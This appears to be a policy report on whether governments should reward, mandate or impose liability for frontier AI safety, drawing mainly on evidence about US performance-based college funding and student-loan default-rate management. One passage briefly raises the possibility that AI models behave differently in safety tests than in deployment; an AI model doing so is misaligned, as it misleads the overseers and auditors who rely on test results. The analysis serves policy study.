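Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay of June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state auditing bill, quotes the essay at length. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of models that failed, as in aviation regulation. In 2024 Anthropic was more tentative, writing that the appropriate standards were not yet obvious.

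A mandate's main advantage is that it covers developers that would never apply for a voluntary reward. OSHA's voluntary programme, by contrast, admitted worksites that were already safer than average. A mandate also needs no subsidy. But it has to get through a legislature, and Arbel's case for rewards rests largely on doubt that it can.

### Strict liability

Another option is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that the developer was negligent. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes this in a model bill for legislatures, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage,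 in one event or over 12 months. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

Strict liability largely avoids the problem of a distorted score, because the developer saves money by preventing the harm itself, though it could also save money by concealing its part in the harm. Strict liability also puts far more money at stake than a bonus for disaster-free years does. Take the two developers from the earlier example, with yearly chances of disaster of 2% and 0.2%, and suppose that a disaster would do $500 billion of damage. If both could pay in full, their expected costs would be $10 billion and $1 billion a year, which gives the riskier one a strong reason to improve. If each company is worth only $100 billion, those costs fall to $2 billion and $0.2 billion,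 because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. The institute itself warns of harm too large for any insurer to absorb, and in such cases the threat of a lawsuit deters developers much less than the size of the harm would justify.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, also covers lesser harms than catastrophes. It requires courts to consider the developer's safety protocols and pre-release testing when deciding whether a model was defective. Compliance with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim, whereas under a safe harbour it could.

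### Rewards for verified practice only

A compromise would keep the rewards but base them on what the developer does rather than on its models' scores. For example, an agency could prefer developers that let outsiders test each model before release and that fix the problems those outsiders find, however many there are. Developers would then have less reason to hide bad results.

California's SB 813 contains a possible basis for this. In the version that the Assembly committee analysed, a state commission would write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law as passed in September 2026 sets up a process for approving independent verification organizations but does not require developers to use one. A reward could give developers a reason to do so. However, the advanced standards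 were also meant to cover "demonstrable outcomes", so a reward based on them could still depend on test scores.

Paying for a list of practices also encourages developers to focus on the list. A company might set up a testing team and then ignore it. Nobody knows yet which practices do most to prevent harm. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined, so a developer could not keep its reward based on findings about an older model.

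### Mandates need metrics too

Supporters of rewards can reply that mandates also depend on measurement. Applicants for an IVO licence under the FRONTIER Act would have to submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they planned to use, and Amodei's regulator would need a way to decide which models to block. A developer has more to gain from gaming a test that controls market access than one that controls a tax credit, so a score too unreliable to justify a subsidy is also too unreliable to justify a ban. Coverage depends on measurement too. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer might stay just below that threshold. Under the July text of the Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

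The reply is sound but applies mainly to mandates that work like formulas. An auditor can treat a score as one piece of evidence and discount it if the developer trained on the test, while under a funding formula, the score alone determines the payment. Gibbons describes how Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, combines measurement with judgement by paying workers by the piece but basing about half of their pay on a supervisor's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A government could also use an auditor's judgement to award a subsidy, so the choice between formulas and judgement may matter more than the choice between rewards and mandates. Relying on judgement requires auditors who are independent and have enough information.

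### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about facts, and evidence from colleges and other public programmes bears on several of them.

1. Does money tied to results change the results? Arbel expects a modest reward to influence how a developer uses its next dollar. Hillman expects little from rewards for complex work.
2. How much of the response is gaming? In the worked example it was four-fifths, but only because of the numbers chosen. Arbel thinks companies would rarely bother to game a small subsidy.
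3. Can AI safety scores bear financial stakes? This depends on how cheaply developers can raise them without making models safer, and on whether models behave in tests as they do elsewhere.
4. Can better funding rules fix the problem? Supporters hope to refine crude measures over time, while critics such as Hillman doubt that adjusting a formula is enough.
5. Who should do the measuring, and what keeps them honest? Mandates and rewards for verified practice depend on this as much as payments for scores do.
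6. Does the answer vary with the type of reward? Government contracts, tax credits and liability relief put different sums at stake, and each could depend on something other than a score.

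## Whether tying college funding to results improved the results

American colleges offer the best evidence on whether tying money to results changes the results, because only some states adopted performance-based funding (PBF). Most of this evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare how results changed at colleges that came under PBF with how they changed over the same years at other colleges. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the policy.

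### What two decades of studies found

*Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough review. It covers more than 50 studies published between 1998 and 2020, according to Inside Higher Ed, and gives the most weight to those that can separate the effect of performance-based funding from other causes. The reviewers concluded that performance-based funding generally had no effect, or a modest positive one, on how many students stayed enrolled and graduated. They found "compelling evidence" of side effects, such as colleges admitting fewer disadvantaged students.

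*Performance Funding for Higher Education* (Rosinger, Shamekhi and colleagues, 2021), by members of the same team, sorts the main studies by outcome. The table shows how many studies are in each group. An associate degree is the usual two-year qualification at a community college, and a certificate takes less time, sometimes only a few months.

| Outcome | No effect | Increase | Decrease | Mixed |
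|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees or graduation rates | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Associate degrees | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Certificates | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three positive results for bachelor's degrees all have qualifications. One appeared only several years after states adopted PBF. Another was limited to science and engineering degrees in states that specifically rewarded them. The third was an increase in the number of degrees without any improvement in graduation or retention rates, so the colleges may just have had more students.

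There is less independent evidence than the count suggests, because several studies cover the same states. Nicholas Hillman, the critic of PBF discussed earlier, also co-wrote 5 of the 15 studies in the table. But one of his five is among the three that found more bachelor's degrees, and researchers working separately from him also mostly found no effect.

### Pennsylvania and Washington

Pennsylvania's State System of Higher Education, a group of regional public universities, introduced performance-based funding in 2000 to raise the number of degrees. Hillman, Tandberg and Gross (2014), in *Performance Funding in Higher Education*, found no systematic increase. The universities did modestly better on degrees per full-time student than colleges in neighbouring states, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared them with similar colleges from other states.

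Washington's programme, which began in 2007, covered community and technical colleges, and other states treated it as a model. Colleges earned points when a student reached milestones such as completing 15 credits, passing college-level maths or finishing a qualification. The programme's designers hoped that rewarding early progress would eventually lead to more degrees. Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar (2015), in *Evaluating the Impacts of “New” Performance Funding in Higher Education*, compared 31 Washington colleges from 2002 to 2012 with three groups of colleges that had no performance-based funding: about 175 across the western states, 18 in neighbouring states, and 64 from around the country with similar earlier results.

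Washington's colleges awarded about 17 associate degrees a year per 100 full-time students. The estimated effect of PBF on that number was between −0.13 and +0.15, depending on the comparison group, with margins of error that include gains or losses of up to about 8%. PBF had no clear average effect on the share of students who returned for a second year. Short certificates rose by 2.4 per 100 students relative to the western group and 1.5 relative to the matched group, but hardly at all relative to the neighbouring states. Part of that increase may be unrelated to PBF, because Boeing opened a large training programme at one of the colleges, whose certificate numbers grew fivefold.

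According to an earlier evaluation that Hillman and colleagues cite, the colleges' totals on the state's own points system rose by 31% between 2007 and 2011, but students' progress towards a qualification did not change much. Anyone who looked only at the points would have reached a different conclusion about the programme. This is a good reason to be wary of a programme's own performance figures when nobody has compared them with results elsewhere.

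More encouragingly, the Washington study found that by 2012 associate degrees were up by more than 2 per 100 students relative to both the western and the matched colleges, although not relative to the neighbouring states. Hillman and colleagues call this limited evidence that colleges had started to support students better, and note that better reporting could also explain it.

### Ohio and Tennessee

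Less than 1% of the Washington college system's operating budget depended on results. Ohio and Tennessee are a much tougher test because they eventually tied nearly all state funding for colleges to results.

In 2018 Hillman, Alisa Hicklin Fryar and Valerie Crespín-Trujillo published a study of both states covering 2005 to 2015. According to Inside Higher Ed, they found no increase in bachelor's degrees, and community colleges awarded significantly fewer associate degrees than those in other states with PBF. The only gain was a substantial increase in certificates in Tennessee. The researchers warned that both states were still phasing in their formulas and had also introduced programmes that let high-school students take college courses, which could have distorted the results.

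The economists Ward and Ost (2021) studied the same two states in *The Effect of Large-scale Performance-Based Funding in Higher Education*, using difference-in-differences and a synthetic control. A synthetic control is a mix of places without the policy, weighted so that it closely tracks the place being studied before the policy starts. They found no evidence that performance-based funding improved key academic outcomes.

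These averages may hide differences between groups of students. *Incentivizing Equity* (2023) re-examined the two states and generally found no effect or a negative one for racial minorities, and no effect or a positive one for students from already well-represented groups. In Tennessee, only white and Asian students earned more associate degrees, according to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *Racial gaps in college graduation widened under funding model*. The Tennessee result is less negative than the 2018 finding on associate degrees, possibly because the later study used colleges in states without PBF as its comparison group.

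### A national study

Studies of one or two states can miss effects that appear elsewhere. Li and Kennedy (2018), in *Performance Funding Policy Effects on Community College Outcomes*, followed 751 community colleges across all states except Tennessee from 1990 to 2013. They adjusted for enrolment, tuition, state funding and the mix of students, and checked that colleges with and without performance-based funding had followed similar trends before the funding began.

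The estimated average effect was not statistically significant for any type of qualification, but some estimates are much more precise than others. For associate degrees, the estimate is a decrease of about 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6% to +1%, so a large average gain is unlikely. For short certificates, the interval runs from about −29% to +44%, which is too wide to rule out either a large decrease or a large increase.

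Li and Kennedy also divided the policies into four types. The strongest type, in which at least a quarter of state funding depended on results and the policy had lasted at least two years, was associated with 17.7% fewer associate degrees and 37% more short certificates. This may not show that larger rewards made matters worse, because it is unclear which states actually tied that much funding to results during the study. According to Rosinger and colleagues, only Kentucky, North Dakota, Ohio and Tennessee tied 70% or more of their funding to results in 2020. Li and Kennedy excluded Tennessee from their main analysis. Kentucky and North Dakota began using such formulas after 2013, when the data end, and Ohio's community colleges had only 5% to 10% of their funding tied to results until 2014. Li and Kennedy took their categories largely from classifications published in 2014 and 2016, which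 may describe later and stronger versions of some policies.

### Were the rewards too small?

Advocates of performance-based funding argue that most states never gave it a fair trial because too little money depended on it. Even in 2020, several states tied less than 2% of their state funding for colleges to results. State funding also made up only 54% of public colleges' educational revenue in 2017, according to Li.

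Suppose a college has $100 million in educational revenue, including $54 million from the state. The state divides its performance money among colleges in proportion to their graduates, and this college produces 10% more graduates while the numbers at other colleges stay the same.

| Share of state funding at stake | Money that depends on results | Reward for 10% more graduates | Reward as a share of revenue |
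|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (the median state in 2020) | $3.8 million | $0.4 million | 0.4% |
| 80% (Tennessee) | $43.2 million | $4.3 million | 4.3% |

A reward of $0.4 million might not pay for the extra teaching and advising, so colleges in the median state may well have done little. A small reward is a much less convincing explanation for Ohio and Tennessee, where the reward was around ten times as large and researchers still found no general improvement in degrees.

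However, the 2018 study covers only a few years of large rewards in those states. Tennessee's 80% formula and Ohio's formula for its universities both date from 2010. Students who started a four-year degree that year could graduate in 2014 at the earliest, a year before the study's data end. Ohio's community colleges had 50% of their state funding at stake in 2014 and 100% in 2015. Ohio also limited how much a college could lose, but phased out those limits by 2015. The evidence against large rewards is therefore stronger for Tennessee and for Ohio's universities than for Ohio's community colleges.

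Until recently, no study had directly measured the share of state funding at stake, because nobody had collected the figures. *A National Analysis of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding on Completion Outcomes* (Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues, 2021) used newly assembled data to compare colleges that had more than 10% of their state funding at stake with those that had less at stake and those that had no performance-based funding. The sample covers 1,091 two-year and 552 four-year colleges from 1997 to 2019. The study looked at particular groups of students and did not report effects on the total number of degrees.

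Smaller shares had no effect on the number of bachelor's degrees earned by Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Larger shares reduced that number by 13.5% to 16.3% after five or six years, and increased the number earned by white students by 6.4% to 9.4% after three to five years. At community colleges, larger shares led to 9.5% more associate degrees for students aged 25 or over. The researchers treat their results for older students as exploratory because the federal data on that group began only in 2012.

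So advocates appear to be right that colleges respond more when more money is at stake, but the response was not a general improvement. An average effect near zero can also be misleading. If a college awards 65% of its degrees to white students and 35% to students from the minority groups, an 8% rise for the first group and a 15% fall for the second would almost cancel out. A state that saw no change in total degrees might conclude that its formula had done nothing, when it had changed who graduated.

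### Were the programmes too short?

Another defence of performance-based funding is that colleges need time to redesign courses and hire advisers, and students then need years to graduate. A review of 36 articles by Shin, Shim and colleagues (2023) gives this some support. They concluded that the funding had not improved completion, but suggested that states that kept it for more than seven consecutive years might see some gains.

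Tying college funding to results may increase the number of degrees after several years, but the evidence is mixed. There were late gains in bachelor's degrees in one of the national studies and in associate degrees in Washington. But Li and Kennedy's average estimates for associate degrees in the sixth, seventh and eighth years of a policy are slightly negative, within about 3% of zero.

Selection is also a problem, because only a third of the states in Li and Kennedy's data kept their policy beyond the fifth year, and those states may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, a state with a healthy budget is more likely to keep funding PBF, and its colleges are also more likely to have the money to help students finish. Some of the difference in results between long-lived and short-lived programmes would then be due to state budgets rather than PBF.

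### Texas and Europe

Texas has been running a new large-scale test since it passed House Bill 8. Inside Higher Ed reported that about 95% of state funding for community colleges now depends on results, up from about 10% under the old formula. Colleges earn money when students gain "credentials of value", when they transfer to a university after earning at least 15 credits, and when high-school students earn at least 15 college credits. Each college's funding depends on its own improvement, not on how it compares with others.

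In the reform's first two years, the number of credentials that the colleges awarded annually rose by nearly 22%, according to Texas 2036 (2026), a policy group that supports it. That is much more than any of the earlier studies would suggest. But it is a before-and-after figure for Texas colleges alone, according to the description of methods in Atkins (2026), *The Texas Model*. Washington's 31% rise in points was the same kind of figure.

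Several other things could have raised the number. The state budgeted $683 million for the new system, according to The Bond Buyer's *Texas enacts outcome based community college funding model*, so colleges may have improved partly because they had more money. Community college enrolment was also recovering from the pandemic in much of the country. And a total for all credentials can rise quickly through short certificates, without any increase in degrees. A comparison with similar colleges in other states would help to show whether the new system raised the number, and it should detect even a fairly modest effect because the change in funding was so large.

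Colleges in Texas exceeded the state's projections, and by 2026 they had earned more under its funding formula than the state had budgeted. One college in East Texas stood to lose $1.4 million even though its enrolment had grown by 20%, according to The Texas Tribune. If the state pays less per result whenever results improve, colleges have less reason to invest in further improvement. Washington's formula had a similar feature, since a college's payment depended on the available budget and on how much the other colleges had gained.

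European evidence differs mainly because governments there have often applied performance formulas to a whole national system at once, leaving no comparable universities outside the scheme. Denmark, for example, long paid its universities according to the exams that students passed. From 2012 to 2016, the Netherlands made about 7% of teaching funds depend on agreements with individual institutions. Completion rates then rose at Dutch research universities but fell at universities of applied sciences, which offer more vocational degrees. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the agreements contributed to either change. The European evidence therefore does little to overturn the American findings, although those findings cover only one country's colleges.

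### Why the effects were weak

Mistakes in the data are one possible explanation. If researchers count a state as having PBF when no money depended on it, they will underestimate the effect of real PBF. Li and Kennedy, for instance, treated Colorado as having a policy from 1994 to 2004 and again from 2011. According to Rosinger and colleagues, whose records start in 1997, Colorado funded its policy only from 2001 to 2003 and then not again until 2016. They also date Virginia's first funded policy to 2017, whereas Li and Kennedy start it in 2005. (Li and Kennedy deliberately counted from the year of adoption, on the theory that colleges would begin to prepare before the money arrived.)

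Such errors could matter a lot for a particular state, but they probably don't explain the overall pattern. Only about a fifth of policy years for four-year colleges went unfunded. If PBF raised degrees by 5% when it was funded and had no effect when it wasn't, including the unfunded years would reduce the estimate to about 4%. States wrongly included in the comparison group would reduce it further, but only a great many of them could bring it to zero. Studies of well-documented programmes in Washington, Ohio and Tennessee also found little improvement in degrees.

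Instability is a more plausible explanation for many states. South Carolina passed a law requiring all state funding for colleges to depend on results by 2000, but the share never exceeded 7.6%, and the state then dropped the programme. Missouri approved a new formula in 2002 but didn't fund it. From 2014 to 2016 the state tied 1% to 5% of its college funding to results, and in 2017 the governor withheld the payments. A college president who had seen this would have good reason not to hire staff in the expectation of future rewards. However, Tennessee never dropped performance-based funding, and it did not get clearly better results.

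Hillman and colleagues favour a different explanation for Washington, that its colleges lacked the capacity to improve. Keeping students enrolled can require more advisers, academic support and staff training, and the programme offered too little money to pay for them. A bonus paid after results improve is also of limited use to a college that can't afford the improvements. Large rewards can make this problem worse. *The Unequal Impacts of Performance-Based Funding on Institutional Resources in Higher Education* reports that policies with a large share of funding at stake reduced state funding for historically Black four-year colleges, which may partly explain why minority students fared worse under them.

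Hillman's point about control may matter too, since many community college students have jobs, and some leave because they can't afford to stay. *Why Performance-Based Funding Fails to Improve College Graduation Rates*, a Scholars Strategy Network policy brief based on an evidence review by Hillman and three co-authors, recommends that states spend more on financial aid for poorer students instead. If either this explanation or the capacity one is right, colleges will increase whatever they can produce cheaply and quickly, and have more trouble with the rest. That fits the finding that certificates rose more often than degrees. No study so far has separated the two explanations, for instance by giving some colleges money in advance and others only a reward for results.

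Small rewards and unstable programmes are therefore probably enough to explain the lack of improvement in most states. In Ohio and Tennessee, a lack of capacity or control seems a more likely explanation, though the short period of high stakes may also have contributed.

Small and short-lived rewards could be a problem with AI developers too. A tax credit or contract preference is likely to be small compared with what a leading developer earns from more capable models, and companies would have reason to doubt that a new government programme would last. Leading developers have the money and control that many colleges lack, but they may not know how to produce some kinds of safety. They could then find it easier to raise the number the government rewards than to improve safety.

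## Selective admission, short certificates and other ways colleges met targets

Indiana's public universities admitted a smaller share of their applicants after the state began paying them for graduates. Turning away weaker applicants is the best-documented way colleges under performance-based funding (PBF) have tried to improve their figures without improving their teaching. Colleges also awarded more short certificates and reduced degree requirements, and many staff feared that teachers would mark more leniently. Outside PBF, many colleges learned to manage the default rate that determines whether their students can get federal loans. The evidence is much stronger for some of these responses than for others, and several may have innocent explanations.

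### Selective admission

A university can change its intake in a single admissions season, while improving teaching and advising takes years and requires the cooperation of many staff. Earlier academic results are among the best predictors of who will graduate, so admitting students with stronger results is an obvious first step for a university that needs better figures soon.

Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus (2017), in *An Examination of the (Un)Intended Consequences of Performance Funding in Higher Education*, used difference-in-differences to compare Indiana's public universities, which came under performance funding, with others that had no such change. They found that Indiana's universities did not produce more graduates but became more selective, with lower admission rates. Kelchen and Stedrak (2016), in *Fewer Poor Students Are Being Enrolled in State Universities*, report that Indiana's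 admission rates fell by "nearly 10 percent" relative to similar colleges in other states, and that entrants' scores on the ACT, an entrance exam with a maximum of 36 points, rose by nearly a point. If "10 percent" means a tenth, a university that used to admit 70% of applicants would now admit about 63%; if it means ten percentage points, about 60%.

Neither figure proves intent. If more people apply to a university for the same number of places, its admission rate will fall and its entrants' scores will probably rise without any change of policy. Interviews are more informative about intent. A team led by Kevin Dougherty of Teachers College, Columbia University, interviewed 222 administrators and department heads at 18 public colleges in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee between 2012 and 2014. *Unintended Impacts of Performance Funding on Community Colleges and Universities* (Lahr, Pheatt and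 colleagues, 2014) separates the effects these interviewees said were already happening, or that colleges had taken concrete steps towards, from those they thought might happen.

| Response to PBF | Interviewees who reported it | Interviewees who thought it possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Tighter admission, any kind** | 27 | 41 |
| Higher entry requirements | 23 | 7 |
| Recruiting stronger students | 4 | 10 |
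| Financial aid aimed at stronger students | 1 | 5 |
| **Weaker academic standards, any kind** | 18 | 41 |
| Fewer requirements for a degree | 11 | 3 |
| Easier courses or marking | 3 | 29 |

(The table leaves out some smaller categories, and some people mentioned more than one kind of tighter admission.)

Of the 27 reports of tighter admission, 23 came from three universities, thirteen from one in Indiana and ten from two in Ohio. None came from a community college campus. The changes at those universities were clearly deliberate. An Ohio administrator explained that the enrolment office was trying to raise the average ACT score by one point because it expected that more students would then pass their courses, stay enrolled and graduate. Some Indiana universities sharply cut "conditional" admissions, which had let in applicants who fell short of the normal requirements.

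PBF was probably not the only motive. A senior administrator at an Indiana university was comfortable with the stricter policy because it helped the university's reputation, and a faculty member in another interview credited the funding only with "a role" in the change. Universities often want to be more selective anyway, and PBF may have given them a further reason or a convenient justification. This would help explain why reports of tighter admission weren't more common where more funding depended on results. Only about 6% of Indiana's base funding did, against roughly four-fifths of Tennessee's, yet 26 people in Indiana and just 3 in Tennessee mentioned tighter admission as a fact or a possibility. Lahr and colleagues suggest that Tennessee had had more time to work out the problems because of its longer history of PBF.

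Tighter admission does most harm if it shuts out students with few other options, and the evidence that this happened is more mixed. One Indiana interviewee said that ending conditional admission had dramatically reduced the number of Black students. Lahr and colleagues found in federal data that the Black share of that university's enrolment rose by 0.5 percentage points between 2010 and 2012. The interviewee could still have been right about the number if total enrolment fell. Umbricht and colleagues describe their evidence of disproportionate harm to low-income and minority applicants in Indiana as limited.

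National studies are inconclusive too. Kelchen and Stedrak found that revenue from Pell Grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, fell by about 2% at both two-year and four-year colleges under PBF. Four-year colleges also awarded more of their own grants, possibly to attract richer students with better prospects of graduating. Pell revenue is an indirect measure of how many poorer students enrol, though, because it also depends on the size of the grants. Kelchen later looked at enrolment itself and found that PBF had no strong harmful effect on the numbers of minority and low-income students. Across 587 public four-year universities from 2001 to 2014, however, PBF was associated with higher entrance test scores and fewer students who were the first in their families to attend college.

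*The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* (2023) reports suggestive evidence that minority enrolment fell as the share of revenue at stake rose. But the paper acknowledges that its confidence intervals are wide and that it could not show convincingly that the colleges it compared had been on similar trends beforehand. The evidence that PBF has reduced access for disadvantaged students across the country is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made Indiana's universities more selective, which is fairly strong.

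Some staff defended the change on educational grounds. One Indiana faculty member thought the university had been admitting many people who should first have done remedial work at Ivy Tech, the state's community college system. A formula that counted only the university's results would not show whether those students went on to Ivy Tech or gave up on college.

### Short certificates

Most community colleges admit anyone with a high-school diploma, so they can't select their students. But they decide which programmes to expand, and some qualifications are much quicker to produce than others.

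Washington's points system shows how a formula can encourage this. Its milestones included 15 credits, 30 credits, college-level maths and a finished qualification, each worth one point. A one-year certificate earned the same completion point as a two-year associate degree. Suppose a college has room for 100 full-time students. Over two years it can take one group of 100 to an associate degree, or two successive groups of 100 to a one-year certificate. If everyone finishes and only the degree students take the maths course, the college earns 400 points for the degrees or 600 for the certificates. Hillman and colleagues point out that many certificates were even shorter, taking only 15 credits, which was enough for the first point.

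Washington's colleges awarded more short certificates, and part of the rise may be due to Boeing's training programme. Associate degrees did not clearly fall, so the certificates seem to have added to degrees rather than replaced them, which would have been worse. Still, Hillman and colleagues note that certificates are worth less than degrees in the labour market, and that some short ones bring no gain over a high-school diploma.

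Tennessee looks more like a case of substitution, at least in the 2018 study, where certificates rose and associate degrees lagged. Staff told Lahr and colleagues that certificate programmes had multiplied under the 2010 formula, and that students could finish many of the new ones in less than a year. One administrator, who complained about the work of processing these awards, thought they mainly gave students a feeling of accomplishment. However, the results for associate degrees were less negative in the later study, which used a different comparison group, so it is not clear that certificates displaced them.

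Colleges can also award more certificates by keeping better records. A student working towards a degree may pass enough courses for a certificate along the way, and a college that used to ignore this may start awarding the certificate once the state pays for it. The student then has something to show an employer if they drop out later, but has learned nothing extra. The number of certificates would also rise if a college opened a new training programme that people wanted, or steered students into shorter courses than they would have chosen. Researchers would need to follow individual students to tell these causes apart, but the studies of Washington and Tennessee compared totals for whole colleges.

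State officials evidently saw a problem, because from December 2012 Washington gave points for a short certificate only if it led to a reasonably paid job or a more advanced qualification. A state college board official told HeraldNet's *Study* (2015) that the revised system put more emphasis on maths credits, retention and routes to longer degrees. Indiana has since taken a similar position, and the formula in Indiana Commission for Higher Education's *Improving Outcomes-Based Performance Funding for Higher Education* (2026) pays least for credentials below an associate degree.

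### Lower academic standards

A college can also produce more graduates by requiring less of its students. Fifty-nine of the 222 people in the three-state study raised this possibility, but most were predicting what might happen. The evidence is much stronger for one of its two main forms than for the other.

Reduced degree requirements are the better documented, with 11 people reporting them and 3 expecting them. Indiana's community colleges began awarding an associate degree to students with 60 credits, however often they had changed their major, and removed courses from programmes that required more than 60. Officials at the system's central office told Lahr and colleagues that both changes were a direct response to PBF.

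Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the colleges removed. Dropping an unnecessary requirement saves time and tuition for students who already have enough credits for a degree, but dropping courses that taught something useful makes the degree worth less. A dean at an Indiana university worried about students who wanted time to develop their own research and felt pressure to move on. Changes to remedial courses are similarly hard to judge. Many students get stuck in these courses and never reach college-level work, so moving them through faster could help, but several interviewees feared that colleges would overdo it.

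Easier marking would be more serious, because the state would be paying for passes earned to a lower standard. Only 3 people reported it, though 29 feared it. Some of the fear rested on rumour. An administrator at an Ohio community college had heard that other colleges planned to abolish failing grades, but admitted not knowing of any that did. The most concrete account came from a faculty member at an Ohio university, where public discussions of high failure rates presented courses with low rates as successes. The faculty member said that nobody told teachers to pass more students, but that they could feel pressure to do so.

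These interviews are weak evidence about whether teachers lowered their marking standards, because teachers who dislike PBF have a reason to warn about its dangers and those who have lowered their standards have a reason not to admit it. (The study's funder, the Lumina Foundation, was a prominent supporter of PBF, so its influence is unlikely to explain the negative reports.) The formulas were also only a few years old, and Ohio was still raising the stakes for its community colleges during the interviews. Lahr and colleagues mention that Ohio could get better evidence by searching its data for unexplained jumps in grades or completion, but they do not report results from such a search.

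### Managing the student loan default rate

The clearest case of colleges managing the figure they are judged on comes from federal student loans. Each year the Department of Education calculates a default rate for every college whose students borrow, including for-profit trade schools. The rate is the share of borrowers starting repayment in a given fiscal year who default by the end of the second following fiscal year. A college can lose access to federal loans if its rate exceeds 40% in one year, and to both loans and Pell Grants if its rate is 30% or more for three years in a row. Most colleges have much less at stake under PBF.

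For this purpose, a borrower defaults after 360 days without making a required payment. But a borrower can ask for forbearance, which suspends payments while interest builds up, and the calculation treats borrowers in forbearance as up to date. If forbearance lasts long enough, a borrower who never repays anything won't default until the college is no longer responsible, and won't count in any later year's rate either.

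According to GAO's *Federal Student Loans* (2018), some colleges hired consultants to contact former students who had fallen behind on their loans. GAO examined nine of these firms, which together served about 1,300 schools. Five, serving about 800 schools, encouraged forbearance when other options might have been better for the borrower. One such option was a repayment plan based on income, under which some people pay nothing each month. Four sent unsolicited forbearance applications, and a letter from one firm falsely warned borrowers that they could lose food assistance if they defaulted. Another firm offered gift cards to people who agreed to forbearance.

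The way colleges paid these firms probably encouraged them to promote forbearance. Four of the nine earned money for each borrower they brought up to date during the measurement period, and eight had no clients that paid them to contact borrowers who fell behind after that period. Forbearance takes minutes to arrange by phone, while an income-based plan requires a written application. One college's president told the GAO he did not mind if the consultant promoted forbearance, as long as borrowers did not default within the three years and the firm followed the rules. Nearly 90% of that college's borrowers spent time in forbearance.

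Forbearance can be expensive for the borrower. The GAO calculated that someone who owes $30,000 and spends the first three years in forbearance pays an extra $6,742 over the life of the loan.

#### Delayed defaults and innocent explanations

Many defaults appear to have been only postponed. Among borrowers who started repaying in fiscal year 2013 and spent at least 18 months in forbearance, 1.7% defaulted during the measurement period and another 9.4% defaulted in the following year. The share of borrowers with forbearance that long had doubled in four years, from 10% to 20%. At the 364 schools whose default rates fell most over that time, that share also doubled, while the share of borrowers paying down their loans halved.

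Even so, about 89% of the long-forbearance group had not defaulted by the end of the fourth year, so forbearance may have helped some of them through a difficult period. There are other innocent explanations for the rise in forbearance. The recession left more people unable to pay, and NASFAA (2018), the association of college financial aid administrators, replied to the GAO that forbearance was easier to get than an income-based plan. Officials also put borrowers into forbearance while processing their applications for other plans, but that should take less than 60 days and can't explain a rise in forbearance lasting 18 months or more. The documents from consultants are strong evidence that steering took place, but they don't show how much of the total increase it caused.

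To estimate how far forbearance might be hiding bad results, the GAO recalculated default rates without borrowers who had spent 18 months or more in forbearance and had not defaulted. With those borrowers left out, 265 schools would have joined the 35 that already had rates of 30% or higher. This does not show that the 265 schools cheated, because removing people who have not defaulted automatically raises a rate. For example, a school with 1,000 borrowers and 250 defaults has a rate of 25%. Leaving out 200 non-defaulters in long forbearance raises it to 31%, whatever the school did and whether or not those people would otherwise have defaulted.

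#### What the longer window changed

Congress had already tried to make the default rate harder for colleges to manage by counting defaults over a longer period. The rate used to include only defaults that occurred by the end of the fiscal year after the one in which the borrower began repayment. Congress added a third year, starting with borrowers who entered repayment in 2009.

Suppose a borrower enters repayment on 1 April 2013 and can't afford to pay anything. Without forbearance, the borrower defaults around the end of March 2014, and the default counts under either rule. Under the old rule the window would close on 30 September 2014, so a little over six months of forbearance would push the default past it. Under the new rule the window closes a year later, so the borrower would need a little over 18 months of forbearance.

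The longer window therefore caught third-year defaults that the old measure missed, and colleges no longer gained from short postponements. It did not change the treatment of borrowers in forbearance, which can last up to 36 consecutive months, the full length of the window. Colleges that wanted to hide defaults now had a reason to keep borrowers in forbearance for an extra year, at the borrowers' expense.

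This flaw was known by 1999, when GAO's *Student Loans* reported that leaving out borrowers with postponed payments would have raised the number of schools exceeding the limit, then 25%, from 352 to 533. The GAO suggested counting these borrowers in a later year instead, once they had to pay again. The department's inspector general recommended much the same in 2003, but Congress had not made the change by 2018.

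By then the measure had little force. The number of schools facing penalties had fallen from 1,028 in 1994 to 10 in 2017. Only two schools received a penalty in 2016, and they accounted for 67 of the nearly 590,000 defaults counted in that year's rates. Part of the decline was a success, since many of the worst schools had lost federal aid in the early 1990s and closed. Congress had also lengthened the time before a missed payment counted as a default. The rate for borrowers who entered repayment in 2016 was slightly lower, at 10.1%, which The Century Foundation attributed to both the economic recovery and continuing manipulation by schools.

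### Who lost money

Colleges could gain or lose money under PBF without manipulating anything. Suppose a state used to split $10 million equally between two universities because each had 1,000 entrants. It then divides the money by number of graduates instead. The first university takes well-prepared students and graduates 600 of them, while the second takes less prepared students and graduates 350. The first now gets $6.3 million and the second $3.7 million. The second loses $1.3 million even if it teaches better than the first and neither has changed anything.

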